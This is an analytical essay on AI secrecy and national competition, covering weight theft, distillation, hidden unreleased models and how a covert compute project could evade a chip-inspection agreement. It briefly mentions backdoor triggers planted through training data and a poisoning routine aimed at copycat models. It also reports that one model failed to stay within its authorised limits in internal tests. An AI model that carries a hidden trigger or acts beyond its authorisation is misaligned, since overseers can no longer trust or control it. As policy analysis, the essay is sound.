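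According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's public Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only invited organisations can use. The difference is that Fable has broader filters. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore also have Mythos's, so restricting access to Mythos 5 protects the model only if Anthropic guards Fable's weights equally well.

A stolen weights file doesn't include the training code, the data or a record of the experiments that failed. The thief still needs all of these, and a large training cluster, to build the next model. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations behind them. The thief can also continue training the model instead of repeating the pre-training. The model would also be an ideal teacher for distillation, because the thief can see the probability of every possible next token and query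 it without limit.

In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, Covino and Delaney worry particularly about this last use. They argue that Chinese developers could get around part of their chip shortage by transferring a stolen model's abilities to smaller models that are cheaper to run. DeepSeek had already transferred abilities from its own R1 to smaller models.

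A stolen model may also do some of the research itself. Anthropic tests how well its models can substitute for its researchers, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for a newer, unreleased model. These scores don't mean that a model can do 50% or 63% of a laboratory's work, and the thief would still need chips for experiments. But if models keep improving at AI research, stolen weights will give a thief more and more of the ability to build the next model.

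### How quickly a stolen model falls behind

Epoch AI found that the top-ranked AI model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Someone who steals the world's best model can therefore expect a better one to exist within two months.

A state that is behind may not care much about this, because a model that is no longer the world's best can still be better than the state's own. The table's first column of figures gives the typical lead of a new top model over three rivals. The second subtracts the 93 days needed to copy a terabyte at one megabit a second, assuming the copying starts on the day the model takes the lead.

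| Compared with | Typical lead | Left after a 93-day transfer |
|---|---|---|
| The next model to take first place | 7 weeks | None |
| The best open-weight model | 4 months | 1 month |
| The best Chinese model | 7 months | 4 months |

These figures come from different periods, so they are only a rough guide. They show that a limit on outgoing traffic helps even if the owner never notices the copying, because the delay uses up almost half of the stolen model's advantage over Chinese models. For a criminal group that can download open models for free, the delay uses up most of the advantage.

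A thief who wants to stay at the frontier also has to keep stealing. With a new leader every seven weeks, that means about seven successful thefts a year, possibly from different companies. If each theft had an independent 10% chance of discovery, there would be a 52% chance that the owners discover at least one within a year. A single theft helps with a particular task or boosts domestic research, but it doesn't permanently remove the lead.

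A model can also remain useful for some purposes after a better one appears. For example, a model that can find flaws in software loses its value for this purpose only as people fix the flaws. But defenders with access to the newer model have a better chance of finding those flaws first.

### What China would want to steal

Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, addressed this question before the USCC in April 2026. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), he argued that China's reasons to steal American AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing.

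The main new reason to steal model weights is hacking. The best models had begun to give their users an advantage in finding software flaws, and Mythos was attracting a great deal of attention. Lohn pointed out that China couldn't try Mythos, so it would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. The companies also had a backlog of thousands of flaws that their models had found and nobody had yet fixed. A list of these flaws would be valuable to an attacker even without the model, and it would be a much smaller file than the weights.

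The argument about testing Mythos has weakened since the hearing. Fable 5 now gives the public filtered access to the same weights, and the British government's AI Security Institute has reported on what Mythos 5 did in tests with its normal safeguards removed. A foreign service can learn a good deal from both. The argument still applies to models that no outsider has tested.

Lohn also described strong reasons for China not to depend on stolen models. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable AI at almost any cost, while China wants its models to reach as many users as possible. It offers free models that are good enough for many purposes and undercut American companies. Beijing blocks American AI services, and according to the US commerce secretary, it hadn't bought any of the chips Washington had recently allowed it to import.

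Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a foreign model, since its makers could have built in their own political views or a hidden trigger. Lohn cited research showing that 250 documents in the training data can be enough to plant such a trigger. He also said that a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 had revealed a routine meant to poison models built to copy its product. Uncertainty about what else stolen weights contain would probably discourage a ministry that wanted to run its offices on the model more than it would discourage a hacking unit, which can see for itself whether an attack works.

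He concluded that China's incentives are mixed but that it is certainly trying to acquire the technology. His examples were recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and copying models through distillation. None involved stealing weights, so his testimony is evidence of a motive for theft but doesn't show whether anyone has acted on it. He also called the American developers relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and recommended that Congress demand proof of their security before giving them public support.

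An American agency has less reason to steal Chinese weights, because most leading Chinese laboratories publish theirs. When a country's laboratories publish their weights, it can keep only its unreleased models secret.

### Hiding that a model exists

A developer can keep a finished model inside the company, where satellites can't detect it. Three American examples from 2026 show how such models become known.

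Anthropic itself disclosed an unreleased model in the risk report it published on 14 August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes "Model 2" as more capable than Mythos 5, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company has no plans to release it. The risk report covers the period up to 15 July, so the model had existed for at least 30 days before outsiders heard of it.

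Model 2 is probably not Anthropic's only unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. thezvi suggests that Anthropic might be holding back Model 2 because it is specialised for internal work, because it is too dangerous to release, or because the company worries about helping its competitors.

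The second model became known through its results. In September OpenAI made a claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and in October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many included proofs that a computer can check. A rival could therefore confirm that the model was very good at mathematics without using it, though the manuscripts wouldn't help anyone obtain its weights.

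The press revealed the third. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Rivals thus learned that the model existed, roughly when OpenAI had planned to release it, and why the company had changed its mind.

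| Model | How it became known | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Model 2 | The company's own risk report | That it existed, and how it compared with Mythos 5 on some tests |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Published results | Its ability in one field |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports | That it existed, its planned release date and a safety problem |

The companies chose to make the first two disclosures. Companies have many reasons to talk about their best work, including investors, customers and regulators. A covert state project would have few of these reasons, but its employees could still talk. It would also have to avoid uses that revealed the model, such as publishing a major mathematical proof, but it could use the model to analyse intelligence or look for software flaws. As with data centres, the known examples can't show how often concealment succeeds.

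Covino and Delaney point out that a government may know as little as the public about models on its own territory. Foreign hackers looking for internal models could then know more about the most advanced American AI than American national security officials do.

For someone estimating the national lead, unreleased models on both sides matter:

actual lead = lead between public models + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

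Suppose the leader's public models are seven months ahead of the follower's. If the leader holds its models back for three months before release and the follower for one, the actual lead is nine months. The three months match Noah Smith's account of Mythos. The follower's one month is an assumption, and a secret Chinese project that held its models back for six months would reduce the lead to four months.

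## Combining the results into a judgement on secrecy

A country can lose one part of its lead and keep the rest, so the damage from a leak depends on what the lead consists of. We can compare the components by imagining four countries equally far ahead of a rival, each mainly because of a different component: compute, algorithms, data or model weights.

### Four leads of seven months

Suppose each country leads by seven months, the average American lead in Epoch AI's data. At the illustrative growth rate of 15x a year, this lead gives an advantage of about 4.9x in effective compute.

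The country that leads through compute has 4.9 times as many chips as its rival and uses the same methods. The rival can find the largest sites and estimate the national total, often to within a factor of about two, but this doesn't shorten the lead, because the rival would still have to add almost four times its existing stock of chips to catch up. Even the smuggling of chips into China took only about two months off the American lead. If the leader paid 30% more for each unit of computing to hide its chips, on the same budget, its lead would shrink by 1.2 months. Splitting the chips among small sites would probably shrink the lead by more than that.

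A lead in algorithms is harder to see. An observer who had counted both countries' chips and tested both countries' models would find that the leader's models were better than expected from its number of chips. That would point to a hidden advantage, but models trained with the same amount of compute vary so much in performance that any estimate of the advantage's size would be very uncertain.

Suppose the advantage comes from four techniques, each of which makes training about 1.5 times as efficient. Each is then worth 1.75 months, and a rival that learns one gains that much after training a model with it. If strict secrecy slows the leader's research by 10%, it sets the leader back 1.2 months a year, so it is worthwhile if it prevents the loss of one technique about every 17 months. At a 30% slowdown, it would have to prevent two losses a year.

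If the lead comes from better training data and the model is on the market, the rival can copy it by distillation. By the earlier estimate, the copy would appear three and a half months after the original. That would halve the lead, though only for the skills the rival chose to copy. The leader can prevent this by keeping the model off the market and giving up the revenue. The rival would then need the data files, or enough of the contractors who wrote them.

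The last country has the same chips, methods and data as its rival, but it pooled its chips and finished a large training run seven months earlier. Its lead consists of one file, the model's weights. The rival may not know the model exists, but if it gets the file, the lead is gone as soon as it runs the copy. The country only has to keep the file secret for seven months, though, because by then the rival will have trained a similar model.

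| Main source of the lead | What a rival would notice | What it could take | Lead left after a leak | Main cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Large sites, rough national total | Some chips, by smuggling or renting | About 5 months after smuggling on the Chinese scale | Smaller and more expensive sites |
| Algorithms | Models better than the chips explain | Ideas and code | About 5 months after losing one technique of four, none after losing all | 1.2 to 3.6 months of research a year |
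| Training data | Unusual strength in certain skills | Files, or answers through distillation | About 3½ months | Lost revenue, or fewer outside experts |
| Model weights | Little, until someone uses the model | The whole model | None once the copy runs | Isolated servers, few or no customers |

A real lead combines these. In the earlier breakdown, algorithms and data account for between none and about half of the American lead, so the lead would shrink by that much if every American method and dataset leaked tomorrow. The part that rests on secrets might have been larger if security had been better in the past.

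Theft of the weights would wipe out the whole seven-month lead, whatever had produced it, until the leader's next model appeared. That is a good reason to spend a limited security budget on the weights first. It also supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' suggestion that a company might protect its weights at a higher security level than its insights.

### How much a covert project could hide

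A covert project has to conceal all four components together. The most detailed public estimate of how much a state could conceal comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development, and each assumes the other will cheat if it can.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, describes how the two governments police the agreement. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. Any AI chip outside those data centres is then a violation.

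The group considered a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimated, with 80% confidence, that such an effort could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving Washington clear evidence of cheating. This assumes that the United States also enforces the agreement competently. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. That is just above the top of the group's range, so it describes an unusually successful effort to hide chips.

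The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, with roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The group's median estimate for the hidden stock is 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone later finds it. In the branch where China attempts a covert project, the project has about 500,000.

At the density of Colossus 2, 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 430 MW. That could be split across 43 sites of 10 MW, the size at which satellite detection starts to become unreliable. If each site had a 2% chance of discovery in a year, a rival would have a 58% chance of finding at least one that year. Chips three years newer might need only about ten such sites, which would reduce the chance to 18%.

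For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend that an agreement track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. A state can only hide chips it has obtained, so the 0.1% to 1.4% is mainly an estimate of how many could go unaccounted for.

### How far behind a covert project would be

With 500,000 H100-equivalents against 100 million in open research, the covert project has a handicap of 200x. The formula for converting ratios into time gives two answers, depending on how the project is supposed to catch up:

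ln(200) / ln(15) = 2.0 years

ln(200) / ln(3) = 4.8 years

In the first calculation, both sides have the same algorithms and their effective compute grows 15x a year, so the covert project stays two years behind. But a project under an agreement can't easily get more chips, so the second calculation holds the covert project's chip stock constant and lets only its algorithms improve, at 3x a year. At that rate, it would need nearly five years to reach the point where open research had started.

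The 200x handicap compares one project with all the AI research in the world, and no single developer has that much compute. Against one rival with a tenth of that compute, the handicap is 20x, or 1.1 years by the first calculation and 2.7 years by the second. The table repeats both calculations for the rest of the group's range, assuming a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents.

| Hidden compute, in H100-equivalents | Behind all open research | Behind one rival with a tenth of it |
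|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (0.1%) | 2.3 or 5.7 years | 1.4 or 3.6 years |
| 500,000 (the scenario) | 2.0 or 4.8 years | 1.1 or 2.7 years |
| 1.5 million (the median) | 1.6 or 3.8 years | 0.7 or 1.7 years |
| 2.8 million (1.4%) | 1.3 or 3.3 years | 0.5 or 1.2 years |

The choice of opponent matters about as much as the amount hidden. At the top of the range, a covert project would at first be only about six months behind a single large developer, which is less than the gap between the two countries today.

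Astral Codex Ten reports a much longer time, more than a decade, before a hidden project could reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. That figure covers all the progress needed to reach a distant goal, whereas the handicap covers only the gap to current open research. A small project would also improve its algorithms more slowly, since it has fewer chips for experiments. If they improved 1.5x a year instead of 3x, the project would take 13 years to make up a factor of 200.

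### What the estimate depends on

The result depends most on whether outside algorithms reach the covert project. If the rest of the world publishes its methods, or the project can steal them, it gets much of the 3x annual improvement without running the experiments. If it instead has to rely on its own researchers, and they manage 1.5x a year while open research continues at 3x, the gap doubles every year and grows from 200x to 6,400x after five years.

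The plan publishes research, which helps covert projects a good deal. To limit this, it slows work on algorithms and gets most of its progress from additional chips in audited data centres, which a covert project can't copy. The 3x may also overstate this help. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that some techniques give large gains only at large scale, a project with one two-hundredth of the compute would get only part of the benefit.

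A new method that made training on a small cluster 200 times as efficient would cancel the covert project's handicap if no other project had it. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, an online discussion of the plan, someone defending the estimate says that such breakthroughs have rarely worked with far less compute than frontier projects use. The historical evidence mostly supports this. In small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, even the gain from switching to transformers was far below 200x. But the list of past breakthroughs is short, and nobody can rule out an exception.

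Inspection also gets harder over time. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They argue that as the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that now takes 10 million H100-equivalents would take about 41,000 after five years. A project with 500,000 could therefore eventually reach any fixed level of dangerous capability, even if it never caught up with the frontier.

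Staying hidden that long is difficult, though. With a 15% chance of discovery each year, a project has a 44% chance of staying hidden for five years and a 20% chance of staying hidden for ten. In the scenario, the AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, and concludes that China wouldn't find it worth trying.

Signing the agreement would slow the United States down whether or not China cheats. A hidden project adds a small chance that China wins and a larger chance that the United States finds out and abandons the agreement. This weakens an objection from a reader of the group's blog, who argued that China would gain by signing and cheating even if its project failed, because slowing the United States down could be a goal in itself. The objection would be stronger if China expected little punishment or planned to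 leave the agreement soon anyway.

### A covert project without an agreement

These percentages don't apply today, because no inspectors are tracking chips from factory to data centre. As a rough comparison, Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled, or 1.4% to 7.9% of the 20.2 million made by the end of 2025. Even the low estimate of 1.4% equals the scenario's highest percentage.

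The comparison suggests that the scenario's small percentages depend on enforcement far stricter than anything in place today. It isn't exact, because the smugglers had to evade American export controls but could sell the chips openly in China. A state would still have to move them from that market into a secret building.

Without an agreement, however, the competition doesn't slow down either. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult but possible to hide. OpenAI probably used 870,000 for research and development at the end of 2025, or 8.7 times as many. By the formula, the site would be 9.6 months behind if its algorithms were equally good and it kept growing at the same rate. If it didn't grow while physical compute elsewhere grew 5x a year, the ratio would rise to 44x within a year. A state can start a covert project more easily today, but it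 has to keep smuggling in chips to stay close to the frontier.

A covert project therefore suits a government that wants a particular capability, such as finding software flaws, better than one that wants to lead in AI. The project could start from a free open-weight model and use its chips for post-training. Neither the handicap nor a count of the world's chips is much help in predicting whether that would work.

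### Lock down the laboratories

Aschenbrenner's case for strict security assumes that rivals can steal almost anything from an American laboratory today. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) goes further and concludes that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated the leading laboratories already. The investigation, for the company Gladstone AI, covers the physical security of data centres, the hardware supply chain, staff, and the electronic signals that equipment gives off. It also considers how the government should organise, fund and protect a national project.

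If they are right, the United States has kept a lead of about seven months while China was reading its secrets. A supporter of tighter security would say that the lead could have been much longer. A sceptic would reply that the secrets can't be worth much if a rival has them and is still behind. The size of the lead fits both views, and public evidence doesn't show how quickly Chinese laboratories would have found the same techniques on their own, which we would need to know to choose between them.

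Penetration also limits what a lockdown can achieve. A lockdown can't recover insights that have already leaked, and any informants on the staff would keep their access to secrets, though compartments would restrict what each could learn. The benefit of a lockdown would build up slowly, as new insights replaced the ones the rival already had.

Opponents worry more that a lockdown would drive researchers away, some of them to competitors. Nobody has measured how many would leave, so estimates of both the benefit and the harm of a lockdown are guesses.

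### Compete in the open

Others treat secrecy as secondary. In a policy essay on two possible outcomes for 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. It attributes the lead in compute to American and allied innovation and to export controls, but admits that Chinese models are not far behind. On this view, the United States should mainly avoid helping China catch up.

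Export controls protect the lead without secrecy, by denying China chips that both countries can count. Anthropic has an interest in the policy, but its claim about compute agrees with most of the evidence on what the lead consists of.

A shortage of chips gives a rival a strong reason to make better use of the ones it has. In written testimony to a House select committee, Kyle Chan describes Chinese laboratories turning to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they can't match American compute or funding. If they doubled their efficiency and American efficiency did not change, the lead would shrink by 3.1 months at the illustrative growth rate. But many of them publish their models and methods, so American developers can use the same improvements on more chips. China would have to become more secretive to keep the advantage, and it would then lose some of the users its free models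 attract.

The two countries may also have different goals. According to Chan, Chinese policy emphasises adoption more than building AGI. A government that wants the world to use its models has to release them, and it doesn't lose users to a better model that a rival keeps secret. Secrecy is more useful in a military or intelligence contest, where a country can benefit from a model that nobody else can use.

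### Hide the methods and show the chips

The comparison of the four leads suggests that a leading country could let others count its large data centres while keeping what happens inside them secret. Hiding compute is expensive and mostly fails, and a rival that learns how many chips the country has doesn't gain the chips themselves. Methods and weights are cheaper to hide, and losing them does more damage.

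Visible compute may also make a rival less nervous. A government that can estimate its opponent's compute can also estimate the largest models the opponent could have trained. If it can't see anything, it may assume the worst and start a crash programme. But a very large visible lead might alarm a rival more than uncertainty would. The leader has little choice either way, because it can't hide data centres that use as much power as a city.

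Withholding a model completely can give a rival a reason to steal it, as Lohn (2026) argued about Mythos. A developer can reduce this incentive by letting a trusted institute test the model and publish the results, as the British government's AI Security Institute did for Mythos 5. The rival then learns roughly how good the model is without getting a copy. The published report should leave out how the model does its most dangerous tasks.

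*AI 2040: Plan A* would make the methods public as well. The reasoning is that companies have less incentive to look for algorithmic breakthroughs if they have to share them, so more progress comes from chips, which inspectors can count. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't agree with the whole plan but likes its emphasis on transparency and wide distribution. He contrasts this with the idea that safety means locking down information and reserving models for laboratories, governments and chosen partners.

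Unlike the other policies, publication cannot be reversed. If the agreement collapsed, every laboratory in the world would still have the methods. Companies might also describe their techniques too vaguely for anyone to reproduce them, and a regulator would have trouble proving it. The AI Futures Project accepts some of this risk because it expects chips to remain the limiting factor.

The disagreement over publication is therefore largely about whether an agreement exists. Under an agreement, published methods help inspectors and are less useful to a cheat with few chips. A country that published everything without an agreement would give up the part of its lead that comes from methods, which could be as much as half, and get nothing in return.

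### When AI systems do the research

All of these judgements assume that humans come up with most of the insights. That is starting to change, by the companies' own measurements. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities. By OpenAI's own figures, reported by Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

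If AI systems do more of the work, fewer people need to know each secret. In the earlier model of shelf life, a secret lasts nine months on average if 1,000 people know it and the rival would need three years to rediscover it. Suppose automation cuts the group to 50, but the rival also has automated researchers and now needs only one year. The secret then lasts 11 months on average, because faster rediscovery cancels almost all the benefit of the smaller group.

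AI agents also leave written records of secrets that human researchers would keep in memory, such as the results of failed experiments. If 10,000 agents each produced a million tokens a day, their logs would grow by about 40 gigabytes daily. A link limited to one megabit a second could carry only about 11 gigabytes a day, so a thief couldn't copy everything. But the thief could use a search tool to find the one page that mattered and send it in a fraction of a second.

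If AI agents built a training pipeline, their logs may contain the reasons for their choices and the alternatives that failed. Such logs would weaken the protection that tacit knowledge now gives the pipeline.

Automation also makes the weights more valuable, because the models do the research, but it makes isolating them less disruptive. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the data centres have such slow connections that copying a model out would take decades. For a one-terabyte model to take 20 years to copy, the connection would have to be limited to about 13 kilobits a second, enough for roughly 400 tokens of text a second. That is too slow for a company to serve the public, but a research group could still read reports from AI systems working inside the data centre.

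The main change for a covert project is in hiring. At 16 H100s per copy, 500,000 H100-equivalents could run about 31,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, if they did nothing else. That matches Scher's higher estimate of the number of researchers relevant to the frontier in the whole field, although a copy of today's models can't replace one of them. A project staffed by copies wouldn't need hundreds of well-known scientists to disappear from their jobs, so intelligence services would lose one of their better clues. Only two of the eight proposals for international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring where researchers work, so most already depend on other evidence.

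The handicap remains, however, because an open rival with 10 million H100-equivalents could run 20 times as many copies. Both sides would have to divide their chips between running AI researchers and running the experiments those researchers proposed. When AIs do the research, the country with more chips also has more researchers, which strengthens the visible part of the lead.

Faster research would make a lead measured in months look shorter. If efficiency improved 10x a year instead of 3x, with physical compute still growing 5x, a fivefold advantage in chips would equal a lead of 4.9 months instead of 7.1. Delays would matter more because each month would bring more progress. The 93 days that a one-megabit limit adds to a theft correspond to a factor of 2.0 in effective compute at today's illustrative rate, and 2.7 at the faster one.

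Automation also lets a developer change what its chips do without building anything. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025. If it moved all of that to automated research, it would double its research compute, a step worth about three months at the illustrative rate. Its buildings would look the same in satellite images, and estimates of the national chip stock would not change. Outsiders would probably notice anyway, because hundreds of millions of people would lose access to ChatGPT. A state laboratory without customers could make the same change without leaving that sign.
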